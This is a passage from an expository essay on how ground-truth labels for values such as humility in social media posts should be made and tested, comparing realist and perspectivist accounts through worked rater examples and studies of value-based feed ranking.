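Epstein and colleagues used 25 calibration questions to have everyone rate the same fixed cases, as King and colleagues did with vignettes. King and colleagues attribute different ratings of one vignette to different uses of the scale and remove them, whereas Epstein and colleagues treat different ratings of one post as differences in perspective and use them to predict how each person will read other posts.

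An invented example shows how the same scores can fit both accounts. Farah and George rate three posts for humility from 0 to 6.

| Post | Farah | George |
|---|---|---|
| A baker admits that her bread didn't rise | 1 | 0 |
| A champion says that her rivals taught her everything | 5 | 2 |
| "Not all disabilities are visible!" | 3 | 1 |

King and colleagues give a simple formula for correcting such scores, here adapted from people to posts. It assumes that each rater's score is *a* + *b* × level, where *a* and *b* describe how she uses the scale. If we set the level of the baker's post at 0 and the champion's at 1, a rater's score for the baker's post is *a*, and the difference between her scores for the two posts is *b*. The level of any other post is then:

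level = (score − score for the baker) / (score for the champion − score for the baker)

Farah's scores give the disabilities post a level of (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, and George's give it (1 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 0.5. On this account, Farah and George agree that the post is halfway between the other two posts, and George just prefers low numbers.

A perspectivist would say that Farah finds more humility than George in all three posts, and that anyone who knew their scores for the first two could have predicted this for the third. Both accounts fit all six scores exactly, so no one can decide between the accounts by calculating with these scores.

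Ratings of more posts might show whether Farah and George only use the scale differently. Suppose Farah gives a fourth post a 2, below her score for the disabilities post, and George gives it a 3, above his. Stretching or shifting a scale can't reverse the order of two posts, so if both of them repeated these scores on another day, they would have to differ in more than how they use numbers.

Even if George and Farah always ranked the posts in the same order, the perspectivist could still be right, because George may find less humility in every post. To test this, a researcher could drop the numbers and ask both of them whether the disabilities post calls more for humility or for equality. If they usually gave the same answers to such questions, their scores would probably differ only because they use numbers differently. If George kept choosing equality where Farah chose humility, he would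 seem to find relatively less humility in the posts.

The rank correlations that Epstein and colleagues report correct for a rater's habit of scoring every value low, but not for a habit of scoring one particular value low. A rater who sets an unusually high bar for humility will rank it lower than other people do, even if she reads the post as they do.

The calibration questions can't easily reveal such a habit either, because none of the 25 is about humility. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that several values are missing. Yet personalisation changed the predictions for humility more than for any other value, by an average of 0.77 points. The model must have based any personal adjustment on the reader's answers about other values, such as caring and tradition. These answers may reflect how she reads posts, but may also reflect how freely she awards points to values of that kind.

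Interpretivists can answer this objection only in part. They can compare how two readers rank posts or values. But to say that Farah's 3 stands for more humility than George's 1, they need some case that both readers see as expressing the same amount of humility. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, makes the general point that measuring something means comparing it with a standard, and that without one the measurement is invalid or meaningless. Posts that nearly everyone reads alike, such as a plea to save a forest, might supply a standard for preservation of nature. It is harder to think of a post that would do the same for humility.

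### Whether disagreement shows that there is no fact

A realist about value expression can argue that disagreement between raters is no reason to doubt that a post expresses some definite amount of humility. People once disagreed by billions of years about the age of the Earth, but it had a definite age all along.

A disputed diagnosis can still be right or wrong, and perspectivists sometimes overlook this. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which defends perspectivism for research on politics, notes that people disagree even about parts of speech and medical diagnoses, and takes this to suggest that ground truth is less stable than researchers have assumed. It also classifies disagreement as irreducible when it varies systematically with partisanship, race or gender, on the ground that it then reflects real differences in evaluation and not error. But errors can be systematic too.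 Republicans found more humility in posts than other raters did, perhaps only because the two groups had learned slightly different senses of the word. The paper concedes that the boundary between tasks with a single ground truth and tasks without one is poorly defined.

The interpretivist's better reply is to rely only on disagreement that remains after training, full information and discussion, because error is then a much less plausible explanation.

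The evidence about training is weak because the raters who split over the disabilities post had only brief training, and longer practice might have brought them closer together.

The evidence on whether more information removes disagreement is mixed. Epstein and colleagues showed raters the earlier post when a post was a reply or a quotation, which helped but fell well short of full information. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of machine translation by Popović in which detailed instructions increased agreement, so some disagreement disappears when raters know more about their task. It is hard to say how much disagreement about values would remain if raters were fully informed.

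Discussion is the most important of the three, because it would let readers find out whether they had missed something. The raters in the study by Epstein and colleagues worked alone, so their scores can't show whether discussion would have resolved the split over humility. Other researchers have had crowdworkers deliberate about their labels, and Homayounirad and colleagues cite one such study on irresolvable disagreement. The interpretivist would need a similar experiment with value labels to support their reply.

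Chew and colleagues studied raters who judged one another's explanations, which is close to discussion, although the subject was not values. In the model, the typical chance that a judge accepted a label was about 90 per cent. Many of these labels presumably matched the judge's own, so the figure is weak evidence of how people respond to a label that contradicts theirs. A judge who accepts such a label may think that it is right for the person who gave it, or that the sentences leave the question open for everybody.

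An experiment on values could have raters score posts privately, exchange reasons, and score the posts again. The second scores should be private too, because people sometimes give way to whoever is most confident. Valette agrees with the perspectivists that deliberation can let dominant people override minority opinions. If that happened, the raters would agree more, but not because any of them had discovered what the posts express. Having them score the posts again a month later would help show whether they had really changed their minds.

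Suppose five raters initially gave the disabilities post humility scores of 0, 0, 1, 5 and 6. If they later changed their scores to 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 and said they had first missed things in the post, most of their disagreement was probably error. If they kept their original scores, and each could explain the others' reasons to the others' satisfaction, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation for their disagreement. An interpretivist should also predict that scores will converge for values such as preservation of nature, where the wording of a post leaves less to interpretation.

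Disagreement that lasted through all this would not prove that there is no fact. Detectives who have studied all the surviving evidence may never agree on who committed a murder, but somebody committed it. In that case, though, we know what would make one of the detectives right, namely what somebody did on a certain night. Nothing similar seems to make 4 the correct humility score and 3 an incorrect one, so lasting disagreement would be good evidence against a hidden exact score. It still wouldn't show that the reader determines the score, since the post may not express an exact degree of humility to any reader.

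## What interpretivism changes in the making of ground-truth labels

A developer who trains a classifier has to label every post even though this dispute is unsettled. If realists are right about what texts express, her label estimates a fact about the post. If interpretivists are right, the label is incomplete until she specifies whose reading it records, much as a time of day is incomplete without a time zone.

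### Five labels for one post

Suppose six raters score the disabilities post for humility from 0 to 6. Hana and Ivan give it 0, Jo gives it 1, Kofi gives it 4, and Lena and Mo give it 5. The developer could make any of five labels from these scores.

| Label | For this post | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | The overall level of the scores | The split between low and high scores |
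| Majority vote after a cut-off | "Yes", "no" or a tie, depending on the cut-off | The more common answer | The strength of each reading, and the minority |
| Full distribution | Two 0s, one 1, one 4, two 5s | The split | Who gave which score |
| One label per rater | All six scores, with names | Everything the raters reported | Nothing they reported, but it covers only these six people |
| Personalised label | Perhaps 4 for Nora, who hasn't rated the post | An estimate for a new reader | Other people's readings |

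The six ratings average 2.5, but no rater came within a point of that. Three 2s and three 3s would have the same mean, so a developer who sees only the mean can't tell mild agreement from a sharp split. Rounding it gives 3 under the rule most people learn at school and 2 under Python's built-in rule. Averaging makes sense for a realist who thinks raters' errors cancel out, but such errors usually cluster around the true score, and here no ratings fall in the middle of the scale. An interpretivist can also report the mean, but only as a summary of six interpretations.

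To hold a vote, the developer must turn each score into a yes or no. If a score of 1 or more counts as yes, the post expresses humility by four votes to two. With a cut-off of 2, 3 or 4, the vote is a tie, and with a cut-off of 5, the answer is no. Treating the result as the truth means assuming that a post either expresses a value or doesn't, and that the more common answer is correct.

The full distribution of ratings doesn't require her to decide which rater is right. It suits the community version of interpretivism, which holds that a divided community has no settled score. With six raters, the distribution is a rough estimate, since each person accounts for a sixth of it.

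Keeping the names lets the developer check whether Lena and Mo also find humility in other posts where Hana finds none. But it also preserves every mistake, so if Hana gave her 0 because she was tired, the developer has recorded that mistake as her perspective.

A personalised label, such as a 4 for Nora, is a prediction. Someone who holds the individual version of interpretivism takes it to estimate what the post expresses for her, while a realist takes it to estimate only her opinion. Both can test it by asking Nora. Epstein and colleagues found that such predictions are still only modestly better than predictions of the consensus.

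### Weak and strong perspectivism

Perspectivists disagree about how long a project should keep its raters' separate labels. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) credits Basile and colleagues (2021) with distinguishing weak and strong perspectivism. It describes a weakly perspectivist project as one that collects and analyses separate labels, and a strongly perspectivist project as one that also uses them to train or test its models.

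*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) allows weak perspectivism to produce a single label. A project can collect many labels and then merge them by a vote, a step the paper calls perspective reduction. A meeting of experts also qualifies if everyone can speak before someone summarizes the discussion. By this definition, the mean of 2.5 is a weakly perspectivist label, which makes weak perspectivism hard to distinguish from ordinary practice.

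A realist can adopt the weak version too. Cabitza and colleagues give two reasons for wanting several labels per item. A researcher may distrust the raters, or may think people can classify the same thing differently without being wrong.

They recommend at least 12 raters for yes-or-no questions, so that a majority can be statistically significant. The posts that Epstein and colleagues collected had a median of six raters, which is too few for most purposes. If six raters tossed coins, they would split 5–1 or more unevenly about 22 per cent of the time, so only a unanimous vote would be good evidence that most people in the wider population agree.

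For the strong version, the simplest method is to enter the post in the training data six times, once with each score. That alone may achieve very little. Suppose the model gives one number, *x*, for the post, and training minimises the sum of the squared errors:

(0 − *x*)² + (0 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)² + (4 − *x*)² + (5 − *x*)² + (5 − *x*)²

The best *x* is the mean, 2.5, so the developer has trained a consensus model even though she kept every label. To use the disagreement, she needs a model that predicts a distribution of labels or takes the reader's identity as an input.

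Cabitza and colleagues defend perspectivism even for medicine. They cite a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images and none agreed with the majority in more than 89 per cent of cases, and they conclude that the majority's labels represented everyone poorly. But a patient wants the diagnosis to be correct, whether or not it represents the experts' views. A majority can be more accurate than any of its members, as Cabitza and colleagues accept when they suggest recruiting enough raters for "superhuman accuracy". Keeping each expert's label is still useful in medicine, because disagreement can show which images are difficult. An interpretivist has a different reason for keeping each rater's label when the raters are judging humility.

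### Instructions that impose a reading or invite many

The meaning of the six scores also depends on what the developer asked for. Röttger and colleagues (2022), whose work Frenda and colleagues summarise, distinguish *prescriptive* instructions, which discourage raters from using their own judgement, from *descriptive* instructions, which encourage it. For humility, the two might read as follows:

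- *Prescriptive:* Score a post above 0 only if it urges people to recognise their own insignificance. A reminder that people can't see everything doesn't count.
- *Descriptive:* How much humility does this post express to you?

Under the first instruction, Jo, Kofi, Lena and Mo have probably made mistakes, and the developer should explain the rule again. Under the second, all six may have answered correctly.

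The developer has to choose between a prescriptive and a descriptive task before collecting labels, because she can't calculate afterwards which question each rater answered. If she writes only "Rate this post for humility", Hana may try to apply an official definition and give a 0, while Lena reports her own impression and gives a 5. Part of their disagreement is then about what the task is. The choice also affects how the developer trains raters and checks their work. With a prescriptive task, she can train people until they agree and treat low agreement as a fault in the guide or the rater. Doing the same with a descriptive task would remove the differences she wants to record.

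Frenda and colleagues place perspectivist labelling on the descriptive side. Prescriptive labelling doesn't require realism, however. A football league decides what counts as a foul, and referees can then be right or wrong about a tackle. A company can likewise stipulate what it will count as humility, and its labels are then correct or incorrect by that rule. The rule will leave some posts undecided, since humility is an open-textured concept.

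Many projects mix the two styles. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which a rater could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They advise developers to state such limits openly. For the disabilities post, a developer could rule out any score above 0 for tradition and leave the humility score to the rater. Epstein and colleagues mixed the styles in a similar way in their practice posts.

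### Testing a classifier without a single right answer

Suppose one classifier gives the disabilities post a 2.5 for everybody. Another predicts 1 for Hana, 0 for Ivan, 1 for Jo, 3 for Kofi, 5 for Lena and 4 for Mo, an average of 2.33.

| Classifier | Distance from the raters' mean | Average distance from each rater's own score |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everybody | 0 | 2.17 |
| A score for each rater | 0.17 | 0.5 |

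The first classifier is perfect by one test but useless to all six people by the other. A developer who built the second classifier to capture disagreement, but tested it against the mean, would conclude that it was worse.

Fleisig and colleagues complain that perspectivist papers often test their models against averaged labels, and they cite Plank's 2022 observation that most still did. They think the underlying cause is that a model usually has to produce one output, and researchers lack ways to judge it other than by comparing it with the average.

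Scoring against individual labels is difficult too, because people are inconsistent. If Lena rates the post 5 today but would rate it 3 next month, a classifier that predicts 4 may describe her usual reading better than today's label does. Frenda and colleagues describe a correction that Gordon and colleagues (2021) proposed, which estimates how likely each label is to differ from the answer its rater would most often give and adjusts the labels accordingly. Applying it to a collection of toxic comments showed that the usual measures can overstate how well classifiers perform.

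Another approach is to have the classifier predict the distribution. Researchers often compare distributions with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D = Σ *p*(*s*) × log(*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*))

Here *p*(*s*) is the share of raters who gave score *s*, *q*(*s*) is the share that the classifier predicted, and the sum runs over every score that a rater gave. D is 0 if the two distributions match, and infinite if the classifier gives no probability to a score that any rater chose. The formula also treats the scores as unrelated categories, so predicting two 6s where raters gave two 5s gives the same D as predicting two 2s. A classifier with a D of 0 may have no information about individuals, since D would be the same if Hana and Lena swapped scores.

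Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of raters part of the system. As Xu and Jurgens describe it in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), the model predicts each rater's vote from the text, the rater and the rater's demographic group, and the user can then assemble different kinds of juries. Suppose that Kofi, Lena and Mo have a disability and the other three don't, and that the model predicts each group's average score for any juror from that group. It would then predict about 4.7 for jurors with a disability and 0.3 for the others.

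| Jurors with a disability, out of 12 | Average humility score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 3.6 |

Each row shows the same post with a different jury. An ordinary average also depends on the mix of raters, but that mix usually reflects who happened to sign up, whereas someone has to choose the mix of a jury and can be asked to explain the choice.

The jurors are still predictions, though, and giving a group a seat doesn't guarantee that the jury will reflect that group's interpretation. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation individually did little to predict disagreement. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that a group's pattern holds for each member. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, politics explained little of the disagreement about values, so a jury balanced between Republicans and Democrats might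 miss most of it.

By 2026 the complaint about testing was partly out of date. Frenda and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024 and found that evaluation was one of its two least studied areas. Xu and Jurgens, who cover more than 120 works, describe a shift from predicting the consensus label to predicting the labels of individual raters, groups and, in a few cases, whole distributions of labels. They list measures for each, but cite work showing that some measures for distributions can penalise errors unfairly. Researchers now have alternatives to the majority label, though most may not use them. Xu and Jurgens also note that fairness tests mostly report differences between groups without a criterion for which differences would be unfair.

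### Matching the label to its purpose

A developer can choose among these labels and tests once she knows what the labels are for.

| Purpose | Whose reading matters | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking one person's feed | That person's | Personalised labels, tested by asking her |
| Auditing a platform | A stated population's | The distribution of scores in a sample of that population |
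| Applying a written rule | The reading that the rule imposes | Consensus labels from people trained in the rule |
| Studying authors | No reader's by itself | Authors' questionnaires, their behaviour and a large body of their writing |

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system for the first purpose. GPT-4o scores each post in a user's feed from 0 to 6 for Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight from −1, for much less of it, to 1, for much more. The system then multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and sorts the posts:

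post's rank score = Σ weight of value × post's score for value

A post that contradicts a value gets a 0 for that value. This suits the purpose, since someone who asks for more tradition probably doesn't want to see people mocking it.

Each user sets their own weights, but the scores are the same for everyone. Suppose all six raters turn up the weight for humility and leave the rest at 0, and they all give a second post a 3. With averaged labels, everyone sees the second post first, because the disabilities post averages only 2.5. Kofi, Lena and Mo would have put the disabilities post first. A model newer than GPT-4o might predict the average more accurately, but the order would still be wrong for those three.

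Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested GPT-4o's scores on 4,562 posts that people had rated for Epstein and colleagues. On average, its scores were 0.95 points from the raters' mean, while an individual rater's scores were 1.07 points from the mean of the others. They correctly conclude that GPT-4o agrees with the consensus more than an individual does, but a score can do well on this kind of test even if nobody gave it. On the six-rater post, a model that answered 2.5 would be 0 points from the mean, while the raters would be 2.6 points on average from the mean of the other five.

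They also ran a better test, which needed no correct label for any post. They showed 141 people two versions of their own feed, one in the platform's usual order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly, and asked which contained more of that value. People chose the value-ranked feed 76.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In a second study, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who changed more than one.

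This shows that consensus scores have some meaning for individual users, as we would expect if readers partly share an understanding. It doesn't show that the scores are good enough, because a feed of twenty posts can look right overall when several posts are in the wrong place. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think differences in how people perceive values probably caused some of the failures, and they suggest building classifiers for different groups of users. The natural next experiment would rank one feed by consensus scores and another by personalised scores, and ask users which they prefer.

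Even perfect labels wouldn't reveal what a person wants to see. Among 47 people who could adjust all 19 weights, their weights correlated on average at only 0.39 with the values they reported holding. Someone may value achievement highly and still not want to read about other people's promotions.

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, offer users a longer list. They began with 145 values from six sources, including psychological theories and studies of online communities, and removed those they couldn't identify in a single post. They also removed those whose labels would depend heavily on individual subjectivity, such as "Personal Preferences". They kept "Wisdom", "Cheerful" and "A world of beauty", although readers presumably differ about those too.

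They then had a language model label a sample of posts for the remaining 111 values and merged values whose labels had a correlation of 0.6 or more, which left 78. If the model couldn't tell two values apart, they would be merged because their labels would be nearly identical. The list of values users can choose from therefore depends partly on how one model labels posts.

To test the labels, Kolluri and colleagues had five people rate 30 posts for each of 12 values, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strongly present), and used the rounded average as the ground truth. The model's ratings differed from the ground truth by 0.45 points on average, and a single rater's differed from the average of the other four by 0.61 points. They describe the result as an estimate of what average people perceive. But the extension uses these labels to rank one particular person's feed, so the test doesn't match how the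 labels are used.

An average is more appropriate for an audit, if the auditor says which people it includes. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also measured which values the platform's usual ranking favours. They added up GPT-4o's scores for the posts in a feed, giving higher-ranked posts more weight, with the third post counting half as much as the first. Hedonism scored highest, at 8.86 out of a possible 42 or so, followed by stimulation at 7.13. They conclude that ranking by engagement favours individualistic values.

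The conclusion is plausible, but it relies on some of the weaker labels. GPT-4o was at least as close to the consensus as a single rater was for every value except stimulation, hedonism and achievement. The differences were small, at most 0.21 points. But if GPT-4o tends to score those values higher than people do, part of the finding comes from the model. An auditor could check by having a sample of the platform's users rate some of the same posts. She could then report, for example, that half of those users find strong humility in a post, which is more informative than a mean of 2.5.

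None of the five labels is enough for research on authors, because all of them come from readings of the post. An employer who used a classifier's humility scores to choose between applicants would be treating such readings as facts about the applicants' values.

### Who chooses the raters

For a realist, choosing raters is like choosing measuring instruments, and a poor choice makes the label inaccurate. For an interpretivist who accepts the community version, the choice of raters also determines which community the label describes.

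Often nobody makes the choice deliberately. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 survey which found that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, were disproportionately white and young. Many projects also don't limit how much one person can label, so a few raters can supply most of the data. Fleisig and colleagues want developers to decide openly how much a task calls for equal votes and how much it calls for expertise. They count lived experience as expertise, so they might give disabled raters more weight on a post about disability. An interpretivist who doesn't want to say that those raters know better can still justify the extra weight by arguing that the post is about them or that they will bear the consequences of the label.

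The choice of one annotator can change many of a dataset's labels. As Frenda and colleagues describe it, Akhtar and colleagues had six people label 1,120 tweets about Brexit for hate speech. Three were Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom, and three were researchers with Western backgrounds. Whenever the two groups voted as opposing blocs, they would tie, and a seventh rater from either group would decide the label. Akhtar and colleagues wanted to represent the views of people targeted by hate speech, and could do so only by keeping the groups' labels separate.

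Fleisig and colleagues warn that labelling can burden minorities who get no better service in return, and that detailed information about raters puts the raters' privacy at risk.

Labelling with a language model still involves a choice of raters, though the choice is harder to see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry that GPT-4o may give too much weight to Western values, and say that this is difficult to detect because values have no objective ground-truth labels. That seems too pessimistic, because a researcher can measure bias towards one population's readings without a correct score, as long as they name the populations they are comparing. For example, they could check whether the model's scores best match those of raters in Lagos, Jakarta or Chicago.

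### Persuasion and filter bubbles

A model that predicts which posts Nora will read as humble could also help somebody tailor messages to her. A politician could draft twenty versions of a message, send Nora the one she is most likely to find humble, and send Hana a different one. This would work whether or not interpretivism is true.

Interpretivism changes what Nora can say against the politician. A realist can tell her that his message seemed humble and wasn't. On the individual version of interpretivism, the message does express humility for her if she would find humility in it when attentive and informed. She might reply that she wasn't informed until she learned that Hana had received something else. Or she might complain that the politician made a show of a value he doesn't hold. The second complaint works only if the values he holds don't depend on how she reads his message, which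 is a practical reason to keep the two claims separate.

Today's personalised models are probably too weak to make such targeting very effective, but the data they need is already sensitive. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that platforms or governments could use value-based ranking to force values on people. They prefer to let users set their own weights, which avoids monitoring them constantly. Personalised labels would weaken that protection, because the system would also have to learn how each user interprets what they read.

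Users can also narrow their own feeds. Kolluri and colleagues warn of a "values-based filter bubble", in which people see only posts that express values they already share. Because values correlate with political views, such a feed could become politically one-sided even without a political filter. More accurate labels would narrow the feed further. If Nora lowers the weight on tradition, a system with consensus labels will still show her some posts that she reads as traditional, because most people don't read them that way. A system with accurate personalised labels would remove those posts too.

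Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can push any value from its usual level in the population, or adding posts that express opposing values but still appeal widely. The limit requires a common measure. With personalised labels, two people with identical feeds could be recorded as seeing very different amounts of tradition because they read the posts differently, so a limit based on those labels would treat them differently for no good reason. A platform could avoid this by ranking posts with personalised labels and setting the limit with labels from a stated population.
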